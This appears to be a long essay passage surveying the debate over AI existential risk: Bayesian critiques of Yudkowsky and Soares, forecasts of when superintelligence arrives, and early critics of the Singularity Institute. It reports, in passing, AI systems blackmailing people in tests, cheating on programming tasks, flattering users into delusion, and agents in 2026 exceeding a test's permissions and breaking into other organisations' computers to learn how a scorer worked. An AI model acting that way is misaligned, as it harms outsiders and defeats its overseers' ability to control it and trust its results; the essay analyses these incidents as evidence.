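Barnett and colleagues object more broadly that no observation could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on chatbots' usual good behaviour, because developers trained them to sound friendly, but they do count bad behaviour as evidence. In an online appendix they list six kinds, including blackmailing people in tests, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users into delusion, and they say this is just what a theory of alien drives predicts.

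Bayes' rule does not allow that combination. Suppose a reader thinks the alien theory and its rival are equally likely, and that the chance of seeing bad behaviour like this by now is 90% under the alien theory and 60% under the rival. Seeing it raises her estimate of the alien theory from 50% to 60%. Seeing none would have lowered it to 20%. If bad behaviour raises her estimate, its absence must lower it. Yudkowsky can fairly say that friendly talk is weak evidence, since a friendly AI and one pretending to be friendly would both produce it, but he can't say that it is no evidence while counting the blackmail as evidence.

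The Mechanize founders also say that blackmail, cheating and flattery are very human faults, not alien ones. They compare suspecting a well-behaved AI to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office. He could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without a specific reason.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay thought the word "alien" was a distraction, because a single superintelligent human would also be very dangerous simply by wanting things that other people don't. This seems right, and it greatly weakens the point about human faults. The cookies are also a comforting example because offices have a long record of harmless baking, and there is no such record for machines smarter than people. Another commenter said that some dangers would appear only in very capable systems, so demanding examples in advance rules out the argument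 whether or not it is sound. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a longer response to the essay, finds that the various arguments for doom share several premises and differ on others. For this reason it is wary of high probabilities, but it doesn't dismiss the risk.

Carlsmith tries to explain why the two sides start so far apart. He calls the rationalists' outlook "deep atheism", meaning a basic mistrust of nature and of intelligence as such, and a refusal to assume that anything will look after us. He argues that a good reasoner has to admit that the truth could be terrible, but that how far to trust a particular parent, institution or AI depends on evidence. He thinks Yudkowsky often fails to separate these points and accuses people who disagree about the evidence of failing to face the truth.

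Collier makes a similar argument about the book. Around 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI by hand, and he concluded that its values would go wrong as it became superintelligent. Now he and Soares stress that developers grow AIs by training, without understanding the result, and they give this as a reason to expect the same outcome. If he would have reached the conclusion either way, the fact about training gives it little support. Collier credits him with admitting that he was wrong to doubt neural networks, but she thinks his estimate of the danger should have changed too.

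In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their agents had gone beyond what a test allowed and broken into other organisations' computers. METR looked into one of the cases and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

Both sides can cite such incidents as evidence. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky can see them as instrumental convergence on a small scale, because the agents broke in unasked, as a means to something else. Anyone who agrees with Pope can answer that the agents were after a good score, which training had rewarded, and that there is nothing alien about that. The companies then paused some of their work and tightened their controls, as the Mechanize founders would expect. But they discovered the break-ins after the fact, which is a poor precedent for a more capable system.

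In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) suggest why more incidents may not lead people to agree. They used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. The two camps differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, such as whether people could recover from a failure, and rarely over present facts. The models had to guess premises that speakers left unstated, which weakens the method, but the finding fits the arguments here, since Pope and Yudkowsky disagree despite having seen the same chatbots.

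Some people have changed their minds, though. In *The Education of a Doomer* (2026), Fernando Borretti, a programmer and blogger, explains how he went from excitement about AI to alarm. He had hoped alignment would be a normal engineering problem. He found the early language models encouraging because they seemed so human, could discuss morality well, and were too weak to do much harm.

The growing use of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for succeeding at tasks instead of training it to continue human text, changed his view. He writes that agents made this way "work exactly like Yudkowsky says". In his account, the models became more capable and harder to understand, and serious cases of misalignment became more common. He gives no figures for this, and the essay is one person's impression.

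His point about training is still a problem for the optimists. Pope's 2023 argument that AIs would be human-like was about systems that learned mostly from human writing, with relatively little reinforcement learning on top. It applies less as training relies more on reward for results. Turner's doubts about scheming also concerned lightly trained models, not agents of this kind.

Borretti also fears that people will lose control even if AI isn't hostile. He used to assume they would want to stay in control, but now he expects them to hand it over, partly because companies and countries that rely on AI will outcompete those that don't, and partly because the machines will seem wiser than we are. He sees early signs in professors who defend having AI write their papers, programmers who no longer see a reason to learn to code, and people who settle arguments by posting a screenshot of ChatGPT's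 answer. Turner, who thinks the case for scheming has almost no substance, also worries about competitive pressure to automate decisions.

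## Predicted dates and how they have fared

How urgent these arguments are depends on when a superintelligence might arrive. Rationalists call a person's estimate of that date a timeline, and they usually give it as a median, the year by which the person thinks a superintelligence is as likely as not to have arrived. Someone whose median is 2040 may still see a 10% chance of arrival by 2029, and an arrival in 2045 would not by itself prove her wrong.

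Forecasters also define the event differently, so people who seem to disagree by a decade may be predicting different things. An AI that writes software better than any programmer, for example, could come years before one that can do every office job.

### The founders' dates

Vinge's thirty-year forecast ended in 2023. He also wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 is still a few years away.

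Yudkowsky expected it sooner. In the institute's early days, his best guess was that its AI would pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, though he said this depended heavily on funding. He also said that he had a target date, not a projection, and that he could reasonably hope for 2005 if he were given $100 million a year. He did not get that funding, but the full range also passed without any such AI from the institute or anyone else.

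He once explained that he arrived at a range like this by starting with his real guess, 2008 to 2015, and moving both ends outward until dates beyond them no longer seemed likely. That feeling is a poor guide to probability. The essay *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* describes a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time, even though they had far more practice at spelling than anyone has at predicting the date of a singularity.

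Yudkowsky later asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, thought the old forecasts still mattered. His *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) compares the early dates and the expected nanotechnology disaster with Yudkowsky's present near-certainty of doom, and argues that people should be wary of deferring to Yudkowsky. Garfinkel decided to write it after seeing how much the "death with dignity" post affected people, although that post contained hardly any new arguments.

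Garfinkel later admitted that he had picked the examples that came to mind, and that they could not support his overall claim about how much weight Yudkowsky's views deserve. He still thought they suggested a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. To the objection that everybody wrote silly things when young, he answered that few people in their early twenties start an organisation because they expect a technology to kill everyone within about a decade. One reader replied that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record, and that critics with cleaner records had mostly never made a big claim. The same reader agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. These views are compatible, because someone can be very good at noticing which questions matter and still predict dates badly.

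### Pooling many guesses

Averaging many people's estimates reduces the effect of any one person's temperament, but forecasts of AI have a long record of failure. Two people close to the movement were among the first to document it. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, who worked with the Singularity Institute, collected 95 dated predictions of AI for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). The most common forecast put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when it was made. Experts' predictions contradicted one another widely and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from old predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no evidence for the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying.

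Ordinary members of the community did not always expect the singularity soon. In the 2016 LessWrong survey, which 3,060 people took, the median predicted year was 2080, assuming the singularity happened at all. Academic researchers gave similar answers at the time and for some years after. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two surveys of AI experts with medians of 2060 and 2061, and warns that answers depend on how the question defines AGI.

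Field also collected the views of 111 AI experts. Of these, 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought that existing methods could produce it. About one in ten of the people he wrote to replied, so the percentages are rough.

Pooling forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person but leaves errors that everyone shares. It can also hide that people are answering different questions. In July 2026, Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second question requires, among other things, a single system that can assemble a complicated model car.

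*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median date for AGI of 2050 from a panel of experts surveyed in April and May 2026. The median for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting general questions, was 2047. The report's definition of AGI is demanding in another way, because the AI must do better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. An expert who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), so their median date without that assumption would be later.

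### Measuring against the brain

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate a date instead of collecting opinions. Her 169-page report estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, one with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. She based the estimate on a weighted set of comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain, and then forecast when that much computation would become affordable. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* in Astral Codex Ten, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

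Yudkowsky attacked this kind of reasoning in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as a dialogue between himself and various forecasters. His first example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a human brain does about 10^13 operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, but nobody had built strong AI.

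Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which graphs can show
- how much researchers know about building minds
- how much computing power a given amount of knowledge requires

Moravec had a good estimate only of the first. The accuracy of his graph did not help, because ignorance of any one of them can ruin the answer. In the same essay, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world somebody will publish another estimate of this type, putting AGI thirty years away.

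Yudkowsky offered few numbers of his own. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously, and conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022.

Alexander returned to the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He thinks Cotra was right about most of the difficult parts. Progress came mainly from more computation, companies built giant data centres, and her weights came out close to the estimate that now looks most plausible. Her main mistake was to expect researchers to make training algorithms about 30% more efficient each year, when they made them about 200% more efficient. Together with smaller errors, this led her to expect the useful amount of computation to grow about 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold.

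The error compounds every year. A trillion-fold gain takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold. When a later analyst, John Crox, put the corrected figures into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

Cotra had based the efficiency estimate mostly on one paper, which measured how much less computation researchers needed to match a 2012 image classifier. Progress on that old, easy task was slower than progress at the frontier. She then adjusted the rate down further. She had said that she had spent the least time on this part of the model, and a blogger called Nostalgebraist had cited this as a reason for distrust.

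The 2026 essay *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* rejects this partial defence. One of Cotra's comparisons used all the computation done by animals during evolution, over 90% of which turned out to be done by nematode worms. The essay compares defending the average to defending an economist whose forecast includes both the return of Christ and an alien landing, on the grounds that the two cancel out. It also argues that a new source of progress appeared, as Yudkowsky had expected, when developers found that models do better if they spend more computation thinking before they answer. Alexander does not count this as a new paradigm. A commenter under the essay thought the effect was limited, because long thinking soon costs more than hiring a person.

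Yudkowsky's view of the date has held up better so far, since almost nobody in the field who trusts current methods still expects 2052. But he said only that it would be earlier and offered a few half-serious numbers, so his accuracy can't be measured. Cotra published every assumption, so other people could find the one that was wrong. Alexander's sympathy for her method is unsurprising, because he helped write a forecast that extrapolates computation in a similar way.

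### Extending a trend

METR's time horizon has become the community's favourite trend line. To measure it, METR pays skilled people to do software and research tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks several times, fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the time horizon of GPT-4 (2023) at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 (August 2025) at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours in February 2026. The doubling time was 89 days from 2024 onward, compared with about 196 days for the whole series from 2019. In March 2026 METR corrected an assumption, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated the doubling time at about four months.

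The choice between these rates matters. Suppose a model managed 16 hours in March 2026, and that a working month is 170 hours and a working year 2,000.

| Doubling time | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | December 2029 |

The starting point is now uncertain too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least" 16 hours and warned that measurements above that length are unreliable, because METR's present tasks are too short to test such models properly. A model that passes half of a set of tidy, automatically scored tasks can still be hard to trust with a messy, week-long project. Nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to replace programmers.

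### Writing the future as a story

Daniel Kokotajlo prefers to forecast year by year. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. According to the website of his later forecast, he correctly predicted AIs that reason in written steps, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping American controls on the export of AI chips. He predicted some other advances too late. In the post, AIs learn to play the board game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta had a program that competed with strong human players in 2022.

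His successes drew attention to *AI 2027*, which he published in April 2025 with Alexander, Eli Lifland and two others, after working at OpenAI. It follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain has an AI that outdoes the best human programmers by March 2027, uses it to speed up its own research, and has a superintelligence by the end of that year. In one ending the machines kill nearly everyone by 2030, and in the other people slow down in time to keep control.

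A detailed story is easier to check than a single date, but it is right only if many details come true together. The title also misled people about the authors' views, since Lifland's own median for the superhuman programmer was 2030.

The most searching criticism dealt with the calculations behind the story. Titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. One of the models extended METR's trend, and in one version of it each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together add up to a finite total:

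4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

So the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. A model that begins at 15 minutes reaches a working month after about 28 months. One that begins at a millionth of a second, nearly a billion times shorter, gets there after about 44. If each doubling took the same 4.5 months, the two models would need about three and a half years and nearly fifteen years. Titotal complained that the result depended almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve, and that little reason had been given to believe in that shape.

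Eli Lifland and his co-authors corrected the models behind AI 2027, and in July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. The original models had given 2027 and 2028 for the superhuman programmer, but his own estimate was 2030 because he had allowed extra time in case the models were wrong.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, concede much of Titotal's point. They describe the time-horizon method as having "huge weaknesses", among them the disagreement over how far the curve bends upward. They now rely more on the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. They call the milestone an automated coder, an AI for which the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than give up using AI for coding. The simple version of the method takes the speed-up minus one and assumes that this quantity doubles at regular intervals:

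months to go = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimates a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which leads to the spring of 2028. But the present speed-up is disputed. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at 4 on average in April 2026. A METR study measured between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. A present speed-up of 1.04 would move the date to the spring of 2030, and one of 4 with a doubling time of 3.5 months would move it to mid-2027.

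Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on programmers' speed-up, company revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same date, and said it made him somewhat more confident. The agreement justifies little extra confidence, because the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, and all three feed into the same model of how fast computation and algorithms improve. The authors admit that they may have been biased without noticing, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he settled on his inputs for it.

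They also compare their story with events. Their first grading found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026 they put the figure at roughly 70–90%, and at 75% the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The higher figure doesn't quite mean that progress sped up, because they had removed old predictions about benchmarks and computing from the comparison. The range depends on which measures they include and how they combine them.

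The authors acknowledge misses in their grading. The chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was close. In the mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government pulls its AI companies into one project, but there is little sign that this has happened. In the scenario, OpenBrain's security can withstand top criminal hackers by then, but the authors judge that Anthropic and OpenAI have not reached that level. Their biggest numerical error was predicting a rise in how much the public cares about AI, when the survey question showed none.

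Set beside the pooled forecasts, the authors' dates are early, though the difference is smaller than the years alone suggest.

| Forecast from 2026 | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's inputs to the simple model | Automated coder | Spring 2028 |
| Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | Median August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | Median October 2032 |
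| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

The August update also clarifies that the predicted dates now assume development goes as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies slow it down, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for some of their work in the summer of 2026, a late arrival will not show that the forecast was wrong.

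### The Olympiad disagreement

Most arguments about timelines take years to settle. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects a slower takeoff than Yudkowsky does, tried to find a question that could be settled sooner. In November 2021 the two chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which top school pupils from around the world work on six hard problems over two days.

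Christiano (2022) set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. An AI had to earn a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the contestants' time limits, and had to be built before that year's contest. Christiano gave this an 8% chance. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem of any of those years, with a written rule for deciding which problem was hardest.

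He separated the two because a gold medal can depend on luck. In some years four correct solutions are enough, and computers are good at certain problems that people find hard, especially in geometry. One commenter noted that in 2015 a program with special methods for particular types of problem might have scored 35 of the 42 points while being unable to make any progress on the sixth problem.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems within the time limits, scoring 35 points, enough for a gold medal. A participant in the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had reported that Christiano said he would concede regardless of whether the proofs were in ordinary or formal language. The market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed it.

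Neither system solved the sixth problem, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen. It had come close to happening the year before, when Google DeepMind's programs solved problem 6 of the 2024 contest. But they took up to three days on some solutions, and under his rule the problem that counted that year was problem 3, which they did not solve.

Yudkowsky deserves credit, though less than the word "won" implies. He had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule a reader who had trusted their models equally would now favour Yudkowsky's two to one. Christiano called this one bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have moved toward Christiano's model by only about 10% (0.92 ÷ 0.84). But Yudkowsky also thought that an AI gold medal probably would not happen, and both men had spent only a few hours on the question. When a commenter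 objected that a factor of two was far too strong, Christiano largely agreed and withdrew it as advice.

The test is unusually clean because Christiano wrote down beforehand how losing would change his mind. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. He added that few people had worked on proving theorems by machine, so the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded, profitable fields, which was their main disagreement.

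Many other forecasters did worse. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of meeting a similar challenge by 2025 at about 8%, with a median date of 2039. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters gave an AI gold medal by 2025 an average chance of 2.3%, and experts gave it 8.6%. A commenter under Christiano's post thought that most people who worked in deep learning would put the chance above 16%. Insiders also disagreed with each other. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (azsantosk, 2023) describes a wager against Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute.

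Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for other bets and found almost none. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth but saw no satisfactory way for the bet to pay out, because Yudkowsky would be proved right only when the end was already close.

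### What the record supports

| Made | Forecaster | Forecast | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec | Strong AI around 2010 | Failed, with the right computing power |
| 1993 | Vinge | Superhuman intelligence within thirty years | Failed; his outer limit is 2030 |
| About 2001 | Yudkowsky | AI beyond the human level in 2005–2020 | Failed |
| 2016 | LessWrong survey | Singularity, median 2080 | Open |
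| 2020 | Cotra | Transformative AI, median 2052 | Open; she moved to about 2040 |
| 2021 | Christiano | 8% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | It happened |
| 2021 | Yudkowsky | 16% for the same | It happened |
| 2021 | Kokotajlo | Year-by-year story to 2026 | Right on several main trends |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* | Superhuman programmer in March 2027 | Behind schedule |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, median 2050 | Open |

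The believers' clearest failures are the dates they predicted before 2005. Those predictions failed on their own terms, and a lack of money does not excuse them, since vastly richer companies had not built such an AI by 2020 either. The sceptics' clearest failures are more recent and concern the speed of progress. They underestimated the Olympiad result and the improvement in algorithms, and the Forecasting Research Institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

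Rapid AI progress in 2025 is evidence against long timelines, but it is only weak evidence for the shortest timelines over moderately short ones. Suppose a reader divides her belief equally among an automated coder arriving in 2028, in 2035 and in 2060. She thinks that an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 was 80% likely in the first case, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. After the gold medal, her probabilities are 50%, 37.5% and 12.5%. She has good reason to doubt 2060, but the odds of 2028 against 2035 have moved only from 1:1 to 4:3, because she would expect rapid progress in 2025 on either date. Ten more such results could help her distinguish the two dates if they were independent, but results that all come from the same growth in computing power are not.

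A forecast can be right about the direction for years and still give a date that is wrong by a decade. Vinge, Moravec and Yudkowsky all expected computers to become far more capable, and computers did. *AI 2027* puts the arrival of its fictional AI programmer in March 2027, five months from now, but its writers no longer expect it by then.

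## The Singularity Institute's first critics

The Singularity Institute asked people for money based on its forecast of a singularity, which gave readers a reason to check its arguments, plans and accounts. Between 2003 and 2012, several did so in public. Most were sympathetic. One was a donor, another had directed the institute's research, and the most thorough helped run a charity evaluator.

### Hibbard on the mailing list

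Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed to make AI safe by training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and then building more intelligent machines that valued that happiness. In 2003 he criticised the institute's guidelines for friendly AI on SL4, the mailing list where believers then met.

Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence built to produce smiles would fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a machine that intelligent was unlikely to mistake a tiny picture for a happy person. He was right, but the machine could know the difference and still make the pictures if the goal it learned in training covered both. Pope and Yudkowsky were still arguing twenty years later about how closely training can fix a machine's goals.

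Hibbard also objected to the institute's politics because he thought the public should have authority over such powerful machines. This view was not popular on SL4. Samantha (2003) wrote in the same thread, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, that most Americans believed in demons and barely understood simple algebra, and called another member's faith in them touching.

The institute later replaced its guidelines with the plan for an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called this an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". He still thought it discounted the politics of the years before a singularity. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were asking governments to outlaw large private stocks of chips, which puts them closer to Hibbard on politics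 than to the institute he criticised.

### Three critics in 2010

In August 2010 Alexander Kruel, a German who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, asked how anyone outside the institute could check its claims. Kruel (2010), in *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, said that he could follow much of the reasoning but could not tell whether it was based on facts or was only internally consistent, like good fiction. He wanted to see the data behind the probabilities. He complained that no third party had reviewed the arguments, yet people were giving considerable amounts of money. He also asked why Vinge, Hanson, Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were not using all their influence to warn people if the danger was so great.

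Yudkowsky was preparing for the Singularity Summit and left other members to find the links. He told Kruel to read the debate with Hanson, and said that scientists had no reason to review very long arguments from outsiders because they would gain no prestige. If Kruel found the question hard to judge, he should account for that in his probability estimate and then give to whichever cause did the most good per dollar. "Suspending judgment is not a realistic policy," Yudkowsky wrote. He also said that Kruel had not read enough to judge the case for himself.

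Then Kruel mentioned that he was a donor. Yudkowsky apologised for misjudging him and said that such a post "gets a lot more consideration" if he knows the writer actually helps. This was candid, but Kruel's questions had not changed. One member found Yudkowsky's thin skin disappointing. Another worried that donors would post poor criticism and expect special treatment.

Other readers gave Kruel better answers. One cited David Chalmers to explain why so few experts had spoken up. Chalmers thought human-level AI by 2100 somewhat more likely than not, but partly because the subject carried a stigma, he had said nothing about it in public until the institute invited him to its Summit. Another reader, who had covered more than 3% of the institute's operating costs that year, thought it would very probably fail. He gave because he had looked for a better group and found none. A third voted the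 post down for its poor quality and then donated, because the discussion had persuaded him again that the institute was worth supporting.

Kruel's post had drawn over 500 comments by January 2011. Another of his posts that month ended on minus 11 points, while his request in November that the institute publish more of its reasoning reached 36 points. Some members complained that readers voted up anything that went against the consensus, and asked for more downvotes. Others thought that many people shared Kruel's doubts but kept quiet for fear of ridicule.

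Jonah Sinick, who posted as multifoliaterose, had a comment hidden after three downvotes. He saw Yudkowsky's first response to Kruel as a sign that the institute's staff dismissed criticism out of hand when they doubted the critic. He wrote that they were sometimes right to do this, but did it so often that they mostly heard from people who agreed with them.

Sinick was also fairly sure that the institute's public statements were driving away the people it most needed to interest in extinction risk. Yudkowsky had said that his own work was very important. A defender asked what else Yudkowsky could say, since he was asking rationalists for donations and somebody was bound to ask whether his work did more good than everyone else's. Sinick answered that organisations commonly reveal some things only when asked, and that a group can make the best use of the next dollar donated without doing the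 most valuable work in the world.

Ben Goertzel had been the institute's director of research, and it had paid for some of his work on AGI. In October 2010 he published a blog essay on what he called its "Scary Idea", that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He said he had never found a full written argument for it. He agreed that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people, but argued that developers would design and teach an AGI rather than pick one at random. He wanted to build early AGIs and learn from experiments on them.

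The institute's case against experiments depended on a fast takeoff, which Goertzel doubted too. Karnofsky soon repeated Goertzel's complaint that nobody had written the argument down. Goertzel's point about random minds came more than a decade before Pope's similar one.

### Karnofsky's three objections

For years, supporters of the institute had been asking GiveWell to evaluate it. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) published Karnofsky's view that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He planned to attend the Singularity Summit that year.

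In 2011 Karnofsky interviewed representatives of the institute, and said that his opinion of its arguments counted for little because others were better qualified. He also questioned Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters. According to the record GiveWell released, Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AGI down if it began to behave unexpectedly, but admitted that the value of such tools was hard to assess so far ahead. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his problem. He thought some of the institute's work was like trying to design Facebook before the internet, or even before the computer.

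A year later Karnofsky had talked to enough people inside and outside the movement to trust his objections. In his LessWrong post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute and listed three objections to its argument.

1. A superintelligence with a "friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous. Suppose the institute wrote such a goal and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the proof. Karnofsky still put the chance of catastrophe above 90% if anybody switched the machine on. The proof could be wrong, or it could prove the wrong thing, as often happens in cryptography after decades of practice. The machine could also have a good goal and a mistaken picture of the world. He thought complex plans usually fail if nobody can try them out and correct them.
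2. The institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then shows the user the result and the reasons, while an agent carries the action out. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. It has no goal that it could further by tricking him.
3. The institute's scenario was far more specific than it looked. It needed a sudden jump to AGI, whereas specialised programs were overtaking people in one field after another and might change the world beyond recognition first. In practice, programmers also judged whether a program such as Apple's Siri was intelligent by whether it was helpful, so friendliness might come as part of building a good AI. Karnofsky thought it over 90% likely that the institute's idea of friendliness would turn out irrelevant or meaningless.

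The second objection mattered most. If the first and third are right, the chance that the institute's theory both matters and works is below 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But a 1% chance of saving eight billion people is worth 80 million lives on average, so the institute would still be a remarkable bargain, and low odds alone could not justify refusing it money. Karnofsky had already rejected arguments from tiny chances of enormous benefits, and he noted that Yudkowsky rejected them too. The tool idea gave him a further reason not to fund the institute, because if tools are safer than agents, a group that encourages people to build agents could make things worse.

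Karnofsky answered three replies in advance:

- Some people said that AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, which would have to be an agent. He thought a tool could go through a fixed number of improvements and then stop.
- Others said that a tool would need to collect data, which is a kind of action. He thought it could work with the data it had and suggest what else to collect.
- A third group expected people to build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought that people in such a hurry would also ignore any theory of friendliness, so the answer was to stop them from launching unsafe machines.

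He treated some familiar doubts as secondary, such as whether AGI would come soon or whether it would bother to attack people. He pointed out that people are far more intelligent than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them, yet have not wiped them out. He wrote that he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been the only objections.

### Doubts about the organisation

In the rest of the post, Karnofsky questioned the institute's competence. He said he had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but that they no more proved their author rational than good essays on basketball prove that the writer can play. He argued that people with a special insight into reasoning should have achieved something with it, such as a successful company, a major prize or a clear innovation. He suspected that the institute dismissed its critics as less rational instead of improving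 its arguments.

The institute also had few impressive endorsements. Its supporters cited Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel, but Karnofsky could find no statement from either man endorsing the institute's specific views. Staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and published little research. In 2009 somebody stole $118,803 from the institute, 22% of that year's budget of $541,080, and Karnofsky had not seen a satisfactory public explanation.

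He concluded that withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than donating. People who wanted to reduce the risk of extinction could put the money in a fund and wait for a better organisation. He promised to read an official reply of up to 50,000 words and offered to help raise money if the institute changed his mind.

### The replies

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become the institute's executive director in November 2011, read a draft and agreed with much of it. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially on past competence, or wrong but never clearly answered in writing. In a comment under Karnofsky's post he listed what had changed since the previous September:

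| | Before September 2011 | May 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | No strategic plan | A plan approved by the board |
| Donors | No working database | A comprehensive one |
| Research | Very few peer-reviewed papers | More due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined |
| Money | Accountant's advice ignored | Three or four people regularly checking the accounts |

Muehlhauser had no management experience and said he had mostly followed the standard advice in books like *Nonprofits for Dummies*. He wrote that lack of money did not explain why nobody had done so in eleven years, and called the failure "a gap in general rationality". When he arrived as an intern in 2011, he had felt uncomfortable asking people to donate. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run the organisation, that the people he had hoped would run it had not managed it either, and that donations had kept it alive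 long enough to find Muehlhauser.

One reader inferred that if the staff had ignored the basics of running a charity, where good manuals exist, they might also be ignoring the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. Another had seen the same disorganisation at several young charities and thought the institute quite normal. Both could be right, but the institute claimed to be unusually good at reasoning, so being normal was a weak defence.

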